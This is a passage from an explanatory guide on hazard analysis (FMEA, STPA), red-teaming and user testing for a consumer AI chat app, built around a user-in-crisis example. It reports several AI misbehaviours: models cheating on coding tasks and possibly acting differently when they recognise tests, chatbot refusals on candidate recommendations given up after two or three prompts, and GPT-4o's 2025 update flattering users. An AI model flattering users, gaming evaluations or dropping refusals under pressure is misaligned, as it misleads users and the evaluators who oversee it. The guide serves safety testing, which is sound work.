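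### Where the method is weak for AI

FMEA starts from a part that fails, but in the painkiller example every part may have worked as designed. The memory row is in the table above only because the team already knew about that case. A user's growing dependence on the app is even harder to place in such a table, because each friendly reply is what the designers wanted.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives an industrial example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. The result is wrong although no single component seems to have failed. The paper therefore extends FMEA beyond components to how an AI system checks and stops itself, how AI agents behave, and the networks and governance around them. This gives the team more places to look, but the team still has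 to think of the combination. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for such combinations directly, and researchers have run the two methods side by side.

Occurrence ratings are often guesses. Older car industry manuals tied them to failure rates, so that a 10 meant a failure in at least half of all cases, according to Quality Digest (2020). A new chat app lacks the years of records from similar parts that a car maker can use to estimate those rates. Incident databases cannot supply them, partly because they rarely record how much people used the product, as Pan and colleagues point out.

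The ratings are still hard to estimate after the app launches. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.05 percent, a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 random messages to find one with signs of suicidal thoughts or planning, and many more to find one that the classifier had missed. Yet small errors in a rating can change the decision. If the crisis number fails hundreds of times a week instead of a handful, its occurrence rating is 4 and its action priority rises from Low to High. The team should therefore mark each rating as a measurement or a guess, and check whether the highest plausible guess would change its decision. It also has to revisit the ratings when the supplier replaces the model.

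Detection ratings are no firmer. The Ontario physicists disagreed about detection more than about severity or occurrence, even after discussing their differences.

A long table can also omit the most common failure. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) had two hospital teams analyse the use of the same two antibiotics, then compared the results with the hospital's incident reports and the views of other staff. Both teams missed the type of failure that staff reported most often. A maker with complaint logs can check its own table against them in an afternoon.

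An FMEA table is useful only if people act on it. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (Färlin‐Helin, Narsakka and colleagues, 2026) reports on introducing the method in a Finnish children's hospital department in 2024. Staff proposed 19 analyses and completed 8, and lack of time stopped 7 of the other 11. The 8 analyses took only about 24 hours of meetings in total, and they identified 59 failure modes and led to 52 planned actions. That is a lot for the time spent, but the paper also notes that FMEA studies seldom report whether failures became less common afterwards.

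The chat app's company can keep its table manageable by starting with the parts that could contribute to a severe harm. Each action needs an owner, a deadline and a result to check, such as the number of test conversations in which the classifier misses a crisis. In its corrections to the joint handbook, AIAG (2020) specifies that the risk and its priority stay the same if a company takes no action. The team can therefore lower the score of 320 for missed crisis messages only once the new classifier is running and has passed its tests.

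## System-theoretic process analysis, and how the two methods compare

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to catch accidents in which no part fails, which FMEA tends to miss. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a ferry service in Washington state that came to a halt, though every part worked as designed, because rental cars could not drive off when the ferries docked. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, as every car on a ferry does.

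Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, treats safety as a control problem. A *controller* is a person, team or piece of software that directs something else. It issues commands (*control actions*), receives *feedback* about the results and uses a *process model*, its current picture of the thing it controls, to choose those commands. An accident can happen when that picture is wrong, even if the controller does what its designers intended.

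*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the loss of the Mars Polar Lander through this loop. The spacecraft's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer received a signal that the spacecraft had touched down. Its process model then showed the spacecraft on the ground, so it shut off the engines, as it should have after a real landing. According to Leveson and Thomas, the spacecraft was still 40 metres up. Feedback can also mislead people, as user ratings did before OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

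### The four steps in the chat app

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent. Leveson and Thomas count anything unacceptable to the product's stakeholders as a loss, which can include damage to the company's reputation as well as harm to users. This example follows one loss, the death or injury of a user.

The team then lists the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the app gives a user in crisis details that could help her hurt herself. The company can control what the app tells her, though not whether she has pills in the house. A hazard should not mention any single part of the product. "The memory leaves out the user's despair" is a cause, and a team that listed it as a hazard might fix the memory without looking for other causes. The handbook suggests keeping the list to about seven to ten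 hazards. The team then reverses each hazard to get a constraint, such as that the app must not give a user in crisis these details.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows which parts of the system direct others and what feedback they get in return. The command traced here is "switch to the crisis response", which the crisis classifier sends to the model. The model then replies with concern, shows the crisis line and leaves out details about doses.

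| Controller | What it directs | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The model and the memory | Writes the system prompt; decides what the memory keeps | Usage figures and complaints |
| Safety team | The crisis classifier and, through written requirements, the product team | Defines a crisis; sets how readily the classifier flags one | A weekly report on flagged messages |
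| Crisis classifier | The model | Switches to the crisis response; ends it | The user's messages in the current conversation |
| Model | The conversation | Replies to the user | The user's next message |

The table already shows two gaps. The classifier receives nothing from earlier conversations, and the safety team's report covers only messages that the classifier flagged, so a crisis the classifier misses never appears in the report.

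In the third step, the team looks for unsafe control actions by checking each command in four ways:

| How the command can be unsafe | What could happen in the chat app |
|---|---|
| The classifier does not give it | A user who wrote on Monday that she saw no point in going on asks about painkillers on Thursday and gets a plain answer |
| The classifier gives it in the wrong situation | The parent of a feverish child gets a crisis line instead of the safe dose, and guesses |
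| The classifier gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The command arrives after the model has already sent the dose |
| The command ends too soon or lasts too long | The user mentions dinner, the classifier ends the crisis response, and her next message is about pills |

Each entry needs to state its context. Withholding the crisis response is dangerous for the user on Thursday but right for the parent, so an entry that says only "the classifier does not switch" would be too vague to act on.

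The fourth step is to work out why an unsafe control action would occur. The result is a loss scenario, such as this one for the first row:

The product team has designed the memory to leave out statements about mood, to protect privacy. The safety team has tested the classifier only on single conversations, where it does well. On Monday the classifier catches the user's message and the crisis response works. On Thursday the user starts a new conversation, and the classifier receives only a common question about painkillers. It does not trigger the crisis response, the model answers the question, and the user takes an overdose. The safety team's weekly report contains no sign that anything went wrong.

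Both teams made defensible choices and no part is broken, so there is nothing to repair. The team can instead require the software to pass a fact to the classifier: that the user received the crisis response within the past 30 days. The software must do this before the classifier scores the first message of any new conversation. Testers can check this by sending Monday's message, starting a new conversation and asking Thursday's question. The 30-day figure is invented, and clinicians would have to settle the actual period. OpenAI's safety summaries, the brief notes that carry earlier warning signs forward, serve a similar purpose.

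The new requirement needs the same four checks. For example, if the software keeps the note too long, a user who has recovered and is now caring for a sick child may be unable to get a direct answer about doses.

Loss scenarios should also cover correct commands from the controller that have no effect. For example, the classifier might switch to the crisis response, but the model might instead follow an instruction in the system prompt to stay in character during role-play.

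The four checks narrow the search, but someone still has to think of the user who comes back three days later. Thomas (2025) acknowledges in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* that new practitioners may get stuck writing loss scenarios, and proposes a more formal procedure that also makes gaps easier to find.

### Both methods on one AI product

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to the same text-to-image tool for artists. The image models of that time are long out of date, but the study remains useful because it compares the two methods on a consumer AI product. The researchers held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated text-to-image models. The lead author then used each method on three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with its filters, and an artist's use of the finished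 tool. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions. Each method produced 22 for the training data. For the model with its filters, FMEA produced 14 and STPA 16, and for the artist's use, FMEA produced 11 and STPA 9. Some findings overlapped. For example, both methods showed that a filter for non-English text might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups.

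Only STPA found problems between teams. The responsible AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters. In the second stage, the product team did not see the results of the filter that checked finished images, so it could set the model's limits wrongly without finding out. The chat app's safety team could also send its 30-day requirement too late, after the product team had finished the memory feature.

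Part of the difference comes from what the analyst chose to include. The FMEA of the training data covered the filtering steps, while the STPA diagram also included the teams. If the analyst had listed "the safety team sends its requirements" as a step, the FMEA could also have revealed the late delivery. The same person led both analyses, so ideas from one may have carried over into the other.

Rismani and colleagues acknowledge other limits. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the developers did not take part in the analysis. The study covered one product, and the researchers meant its lists to be illustrative, not complete. They also note that predictions about failures that have not happened yet are hard to validate.

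Leveson and Thomas make much stronger claims for STPA. They write that in every comparison, it found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and other researchers have had more mixed results. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system and found that they produced similar results.

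In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students analyse the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students, who had little or no experience with the methods, identified a greater number of distinct safety requirements with STPA than with FMEA, but STPA took them longer. They found the methods about equally easy to use. A product team trying STPA for the first time should probably expect results like the students', including the extra time, rather than the savings promised in the handbook.

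### Adapting STPA to AI

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) adapted STPA into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people without safety training. They developed it on three cases: a system that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image tools. STPA's steps needed only small changes. One was to broaden the losses considered, because an AI product can harm people's privacy or autonomy as well as their health. The guideline therefore recommends identifying losses by consulting published lists of AI harms and the people affected.

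The three cases produced three main types of unsafe control action. The first involves a malfunction, such as an insulin pump not releasing a dose when the patient needs it. The second comes from misuse or a poor design decision, such as a badly chosen filter threshold. The third comes from poor communication, such as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet them before launch.

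Missing feedback between teams was a common cause. Model developers, for example, often use data that another group collected, and have no established way to report problems to that group. A company that builds a chat app on a supplier's model can be in a similar position. If the supplier replaces the model without warning, the app's crisis response may no longer work as it did in testing, so the supplier belongs in the control structure too.

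STPA and PHASE both describe every relationship as control and feedback, which leaves out much of what happens when people influence each other or decide something together. This gap could matter for a companion app, because a user who slowly comes to depend on it is neither simply directing the app nor following its orders. There is also little evidence yet that beginners can use PHASE well, since only four graduate students tested an early draft.

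*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues for using the method at the companies that build the most advanced models. In 2025 those companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. The paper argues that a company without a systematic method cannot be very confident that it has missed nothing important. This argument supports working systematically more than it supports STPA in particular, and the paper accepts that other systematic methods might find the same problems.

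Companies may object that STPA is slow, expensive and subjective. According to the paper, a team can limit the analysis to the losses it cares about most, and expert judgement may be the best available guide when data on severe harms are scarce. The first point suits the chat app, whose team can analyse deaths first and wrong opening hours later. The second is weaker for a product with 200 million messages a week, because its maker can measure many failures and should not rely on judgement for those.

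### Language models as assistants

STPA involves a lot of tedious listing, and a language model can do much of it. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Finding the hazards for all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With the model's help, they then merged the hazards into 50, which is still at least five times as many as the handbook suggests.

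Some of the results were useful. Hong and colleagues had planned a dashboard to monitor the app, but the analysis showed that nothing in their design ensured that anyone would look at it, so they added automated alerts and a monthly check-in with the operator. But a long list of hazards also makes it harder to decide what matters. As illustrations, they worked out controls for three of the 50 hazards. Those three concerned personalisation, monitoring and the withdrawal of consent, while the list also included sending hikers out in hazardous conditions, which could kill someone. A company working from such a list could easily spend its time on the wrong hazards.

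The length of the list also depends on the model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), five models analysed automatic brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller under the same instructions. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The longer list may contain important cases that the shorter one missed, or more padding. No safety engineers scored the analyses, so the study doesn't show which list was better.

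The paper's main idea is to apply STPA to the analysis tool itself. Such a tool can cite a safety standard that does not exist, write a requirement too vague to test, or email a report before anyone has dealt with its errors. Tetteh and colleagues built safeguards against these problems into ordinary software around the model. For every command, the software creates a blank for each of the four ways the command could be unsafe, and the model must fill in each blank or explain why that way does not apply. The software also holds back the final report until the errors are gone or an engineer justifies an override in writing.

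They also gave the model 21 rules for doing the analysis, such as not inventing standards. On 20 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the rules raised its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. This is a large improvement, although the researchers wrote both the rules and the scoring guide. In an earlier trial, stronger rules seemed to make the tool find more of its own hazards, but the effect disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

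The chat app's team could use a model to fill in the four blanks for every command in the control structure. The team should then check each entry and add situations from its own complaint logs, because a model given only a description of the product can't draw on users' complaints.

### Choosing a method

Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA earlier than FMEA, because interactions between a system's parts are often harder to change than a single part. They suggest that people with a view of the whole system carry out STPA and people who know a particular part or process well carry out FMEA.

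For the chat app, this means that members of the product and safety teams use STPA together on crisis handling while the memory is still only a design. FMEA suits the texting tool and the list of crisis numbers, which have definite functions that can fail. The team can also copy the unsafe control actions into its FMEA table, so each one gets an owner and a deadline.

STPA does not rate likelihood, so the team does not have to guess at occurrence scores. But it also gives the team no way to tell common problems from rare ones. The team can still rank its findings by severity, because STPA links each unsafe control action to a hazard and a loss.

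A maker with time for only one method should choose based on how its worst harm would likely happen. FMEA is the simpler choice if the likely cause is a part that breaks, but STPA is more likely to find a harm caused by a combination of parts, teams and suppliers that each do their job. The chat app's maker should choose STPA because the app's worst harms involve users in crisis, and its handling of them depends on two teams, a classifier, a memory and a rented model.

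Neither method has to take long. At 10 to 12 hours per analysis, applying both methods to three stages would take 60 to 72 hours, plus the time to gather information. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. Larger analyses take longer. The paper cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had known from the start about the defects they found.

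The Google pilot comes closest to showing a practical benefit from STPA, but it relies on a judgement made in hindsight, and it concerned reliability rather than injuries to users. The comparisons of FMEA and STPA mostly cover what each method finds, such as failure modes, unsafe control actions or safety requirements, and do not track a product after release to see whether fewer people get hurt. The evidence for FMEA also lacks this kind of follow-up.

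A company can collect some of this evidence itself by checking, after each serious incident, whether either analysis had identified the cause and whether anyone had acted on it. If neither analysis had identified the cause, the team should add it and look for similar cases. If one had but nobody acted on it, the company should find out why before it pays for more analysis.

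## Red-teaming

The chat app's hazard analysis produces predictions, for example that a user who wrote about despair on Monday will get a plain answer about painkillers on Thursday. Red-teamers test these predictions by trying to make the app fail. They also find failures that nobody predicted, but red-teaming is a poor way to measure how common any of these failures are.

A round of red-teaming has eight steps:

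1. Choose hazards from the analysis.
2. Choose testers who understand those hazards.
3. Write down what counts as a failure.
4. Run single messages and long conversations.
5. Grade the replies.
6. Fix the causes of the failures.
7. Retest with the old cases and with new ones.
8. Keep the cases, and run them again whenever the product changes.

### Choosing the hazards and the testers

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe more than 80 operations by Microsoft's AI Red Team. They recommend starting with what could happen to people and working backwards to how it could happen. A team that starts with a clever attack often finds problems that would never matter outside the test. For the chat app, the unsafe control actions from STPA and the FMEA rows with a severity of 9 or 10 are good starting points.

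The list also depends on what the product can do. The chat app has a voice, so testers have to talk to it as well as type. Outside testers of the speech feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked, according to Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. Typed tests could not have revealed this. Microsoft's team similarly found that a model that accepts both text and images had much weaker safeguards for images.

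Some testers should play users who aren't attacking the product. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on harmful content than when an attacker extracts the same content, yet most research assumes an attacker. Their testers have played users who are bereaved, want mental health advice or intend self-harm.

No single group of testers can cover all of this:

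| Testers | What they might find in the chat app | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | A way to read another user's memory | A polite reply that makes a crisis worse |
| Clinicians | A reassuring reply that feeds a delusion | Technical tricks |
| Advocates for teenagers | Romantic role-play with a 14-year-old | Harms to older users |
| Native speakers | A crisis message in Tagalog that the classifier scores as mild | Failures in languages they don't speak |
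| Paid crowds | Odd failures that come from many different people using the app | Harms that take expertise to recognise |
| Automated attackers | Rare failures, after many thousands of attempts | Harms that the automated grader doesn't recognise |

The company may need native speakers more for some languages than for others. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, and refusals carried over surprisingly well even though the safety training was only in English. It is unclear whether this holds for less widely used languages, so the company should start with native speakers of those.

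### The instructions limit the findings

Red-teamers mostly find the harms they are told to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five models, using the same AI attacker with varied instructions. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). An exercise therefore can't rule out harms that its instructions omitted.

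Instructions with worked examples had a success rate of 21.7 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for those without. Instructions that defined the harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't, 15.1 percent compared with 18.7 percent. Other differences between the five templates that Feffer and colleagues adapted may explain these two results, and human testers may respond differently. Still, the chat app's team could easily give its testers examples and keep the detailed definitions for the graders.

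Reusing published test prompts also narrows the search, because practitioners adopt the prompts' categories of harm and overlook risks outside them, according to interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026). The chat app's company could reserve a fifth of its testers' hours for exploration with no assigned topic.

### Automated attackers

Human red-teamers are slow and expensive, so companies also train or prompt models to generate attacks. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained small models at OpenAI to attack GPT-4 Turbo. An attacker rewarded only for success succeeded 96 percent of the time by making nearly the same attack over and over. Attackers also rewarded for variety succeeded 79 to 86 percent of the time, with much more varied attacks.

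Even those figures overstate the attackers' success. An attack counted as successful if OpenAI's general moderation filter flagged the reply. When the researchers checked whether the reply did what the attacker was supposed to elicit, the success rate for the more varied attackers fell to 3 percent. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that an automated attacker can also learn to fool the grader instead of the product. A 96 percent success rate in a test report could reflect a single weakness, so a company should ask how many different weaknesses the attacks found.

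Anthropic's Petri, a free tool released in October 2025, uses an "auditor" model to play the user over many turns and a "judge" model to score the transcript. Anthropic first ran it on 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic, testing a new idea takes only minutes of hands-on work. The chat app's team could describe the widower who talks to the app every evening, simulate hundreds of conversations with variations of him overnight, and read the worst-scoring transcripts in the morning.

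A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their realism score, which measures how hard a test is to tell from real use, rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The tested models cheated on their coding tasks about as often as before, which is mildly reassuring, though a simulated crisis could be easier to spot than a simulated coding job. The chat app's team should still give the auditor the app's real system prompt and realistic memories.

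### The welfare of testers

Red-teamers may spend whole days thinking like abusers or reading about suicide. Ahmad and colleagues warn of psychological harm, especially to testers from marginalised groups, and call for informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers need a way to stop when they have had enough.

Testers of the chat app should consent to each topic separately. Someone who agrees to test scams has not agreed to role-play self-harm, and should be able to decline a topic without losing pay. A tester who has lived through a suicidal crisis may spot failures that others miss, but is also more likely to be hurt by the work, so that person should choose their own hours and have a clinician to call. The advocates can play the teenagers so that no real teenager has to read the worst replies.

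Automation reduces red-teamers' exposure to disturbing content but doesn't end it. Feffer and colleagues used an AI attacker, an AI target and an AI grader, and still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the results.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The company has to write its rules for what counts as a failure before testing starts, because the failure rate depends heavily on them. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time, while nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. A company that chooses its definition after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the one that gives the lower rate.

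Factual accuracy alone is too weak a rule for the chat app, since the answer on Thursday was accurate. The team could instead ask three yes-or-no questions about each reply to the user in crisis:

- Does it contain an amount that could help her hurt herself?
- Does it leave out the crisis line?
- Does it ignore what she said on Monday?

Any "yes" is a failure. The case of the parent with a feverish child needs a separate rule that a reply fails if it omits the safe dose. Without this rule, a model that refused every question about painkillers would get a perfect score.

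### Running and grading the conversations

A model's replies to the same message vary, so testers should send each message many times. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it ran each prompt 50 times. Fifty tries will almost certainly reveal a failure that happens one time in ten, but they have about a 60 percent chance of missing one that happens one time in a hundred.

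Some failures, like the painkiller answer on Thursday, appear only across several conversations, and others appear only late in a long one. To test the classifier that misses late messages, the tester chats about ordinary things for a hundred turns before mentioning despair. Each record should include the whole conversation, the type of harm, its severity and the reason for that rating, as Ahmad and colleagues suggest. It should also include the product version and the account's settings.

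Thousands of conversations are too many for people to read, so a model usually does most of the grading. It can do this well if the question is narrow. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judged whether replies contained one named violation. The model agreed with the people 86.7 percent of the time, and the people agreed with each other 88.9 percent. *Chain of Risk* (2026) also found, on 80 examples, that model graders matched people about as well as people matched each other.

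Sorting replies into several categories is harder. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a person and an automated grader gave 72 of 105 replies the same label. They agreed on 35 of the 38 replies the person labelled as compliance and 18 of the 21 labelled as refusals, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled as "safe help". The chat app's crisis response, which offers support and withholds the dose, is a "safe help" reply.

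Using several models to grade replies doesn't necessarily make the grades reliable. Three models graded about 280,000 replies for *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) and were unanimous on only 22 percent of them, although two of the three were small and better models might agree more often. Human raters also disagree. Three researchers rated replies for *CHASE* (2026), and the agreement between each pair, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.47 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

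The chat app's team can check its grader model in a day or two by having the model and two clinicians separately grade the same 100 crisis replies. If the model agrees with the clinicians on a question about as often as they agree with each other, it can grade that question at scale. Clinicians should keep grading the other questions.

### Fixing, retesting and keeping the cases

Suppose testers run 200 versions of the Monday-and-Thursday test and 14 fail. The company needs to fix the cause, for example by passing Monday's warning sign to the classifier. Blocking the 14 messages that caused trouble isn't enough, because the next user will word hers differently.

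The retest should include the 14 old cases, to confirm the fix, and 200 new ones, to check whether it works on others. It should also include some cases involving worried parents, because a fix can create a new problem. Microsoft's team repeated this cycle of testing and fixing several times for its Phi-3 models. When a conversation looks bad but breaks no existing rule, the company has to decide whether to write a new one.

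The old cases become *regression tests*, which the company reruns whenever it changes the system prompt or the supplier replaces the model. The company can also use a language model to expand a small collection. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like its testers' and used a classifier to check how the system handled them. The chat app's company should keep some cases away from the engineers who tune the product, who may otherwise tune it to pass the tests without making it safer.

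### What a clean run proves

If the team now runs 3,000 tests without a failure, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent, but not that it is zero. If the rate were 0.1 percent, each test would pass with a probability of 0.999, and all 3,000 would pass with a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely. When no test fails, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate upper limit at 95 percent confidence.

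In an app with 200 million messages a week, a 0.1 percent rate of bad replies means 200,000 bad replies a week. If the tests covered only messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or planning, the limit applies only to those messages, of which there would be about 100,000 a week at OpenAI's estimated rate.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Bad replies a week, if the tests represent all messages | Bad replies a week, if they represent crisis messages |
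|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200,000 | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20,000 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2,000 | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true numbers could be far lower. But they also depend on assumptions that red-teaming usually breaks.

Adversarial tests don't measure how often users get bad replies, because testers choose messages they expect to cause trouble. If 2 percent of their attempts succeed, that doesn't mean 2 percent of users get a bad reply. Nor does a test with no failures show that the real rate is low, because a lonely widower may say something no attacker would think of trying. To estimate the real rate, the company needs a random sample of ordinary conversations or tests with ordinary users.

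The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 100 scenarios repeated 30 times each, and the app tends to pass or fail a given scenario consistently, they provide little more information than 100 tests, and the limit is close to 3 percent. Finally, the grader has to detect failures. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

### Testing the finished product

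A test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections shows what can happen when testers don't use the finished product. McQue (2026) reported on the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it, and it used real voters' questions, which brought it closer to ordinary use than red-teaming is. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story. Errors in 5.9 percent of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

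The error rate depended heavily on the choice of questions. The Stochastic Parrot's automated comparison of the news coverage, *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), reports an error rate of 5.1 percent across all the voter questions in the same study.

Anthropic objected that the testers had done some of the testing through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the developer interface and the website and found them similar. If so, the missing safeguards probably don't explain much of Claude's error rate. CBS News reported that Meta had raised a similar objection to an earlier election test, in which the testers had used a model meant for developers. Meta said its consumer product mostly referred people to authoritative sources when it got the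 same questions.

A maker can avoid this argument by testing the product its users will use. For the chat app, that means the phone app with the real system prompt, classifiers, memory and account settings, including those for teenagers. Common Sense Media has tested teen accounts on other products. Testing through a developer interface would miss failures in the app's screens, such as a crisis line hidden behind a menu.

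Ahmad and colleagues point out that only the live product shows the full set of safeguards, including the systems that detect and respond to abuse. But users may run into failures there before testers do. The chat app's company could set up a private copy of the whole product, with its human reviewers on duty, and test that before release. The developer interface is still useful for running large numbers of tests. The team can run 30,000 there, repeat 500 of them in the app and compare the results, much as the nonprofit did.

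### Reassurance or measurement

NPR also ran a small test in which five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, four of them listed candidates to consider. OpenAI replied that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for voting advice made up about 0.01 percent of American Claude conversations in one September week. The test showed that the refusals were easy to get past, although both companies have a point that such requests are uncommon.

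Critics say companies use red-teaming to reassure the public without measuring the risk. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that an exercise usually ends once harmful content appears. The exercise seldom shows whether anyone could use the content, or what the same person could have found with a web search.

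The web-search comparison makes most sense for deliberate misuse. If instructions for a crime are already easy to find, the app may add little danger by repeating them. The comparison works less well for the user in crisis. The dose may be printed on the packet, but the app answered her without taking into account what she had told it about how she felt.

The companies' own researchers largely accept the broader criticism. Ahmad and colleagues say red-teaming is not a panacea, and Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish it from benchmarking, which compares models on a fixed set of questions. They defend it as a way to discover harms that no benchmark covers yet. GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices is a good example. Feffer and Sinha also accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private.

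The criticism is right about what companies may claim from red-teaming, but it is not a reason to stop doing it. An outsider learns almost nothing from the statement "We red-teamed the app." The chat app's company should publish the hazards it tested, the instructions it gave, the version it used, the number of attempts and failures for each hazard, and which failures it has not fixed. If the instructions would help attackers, the company can describe them in general terms, as Feffer and colleagues suggest.

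## Testing with users

Red-teamers can show that the chat app is capable of a bad reply, but not how weeks of ordinary replies affect users. The company has to test with users to learn that. The main difficulty is that people often like a version of the app that is bad for them.

### Five kinds of test

Suppose the company has built a new version of the app with a warmer personality. It could test the new version in five ways:

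| Test | How it works | What it can show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderated session | A researcher watches one person use the app for an hour | Confusion, such as a user who takes the crisis banner for an advertisement | Slow harms, and anything people won't do while someone is watching |
| Trusted testers | A few hundred volunteers use the new version and report what bothers them | Odd behaviour that no other test covers | The reactions of people less enthusiastic than the volunteers |
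| Diary or survey study | Users answer a few questions every evening, or one longer questionnaire | How people feel, and what they do after closing the app | Whether the app is the cause |
| Randomised trial over weeks | Chance decides which consenting users get which version, and researchers measure how everyone is doing before and after | Whether the new version caused a change | Rare harms, and harms that take longer than the trial |
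| A/B test | Randomly chosen users get the new version in ordinary use, and the company compares ratings and usage | Small average differences in real use | Harms that don't lower ratings or usage |

A moderated session suits the texting tool because the researcher can ask someone to send a message and see whether she checks the recipient first. For the widower who talks to the app every evening, researchers can use a diary study, since his entries might show after two weeks that he has stopped phoning his sister.

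An A/B test is also a randomised experiment, so it can establish cause. Its weakness is usually what the company chooses to measure. Suppose 100,000 users get the new version. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 150 of them will show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. If their satisfaction fell from 4 to 1 on a five-point scale and everyone else's stayed at 4, the average would drop only to 3.9955. If the new version flattered those 150 people, their satisfaction might rise.

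### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had A/B test results and expert opinions before it released the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company's account and the New York Times reporting agree on the outline but differ on some important details.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model in training for the kind of reply that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts without users, generally looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter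 them at the expense of truth or their interests. The launch process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' unease and decided to launch the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear to the company that the model was not behaving as it should. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

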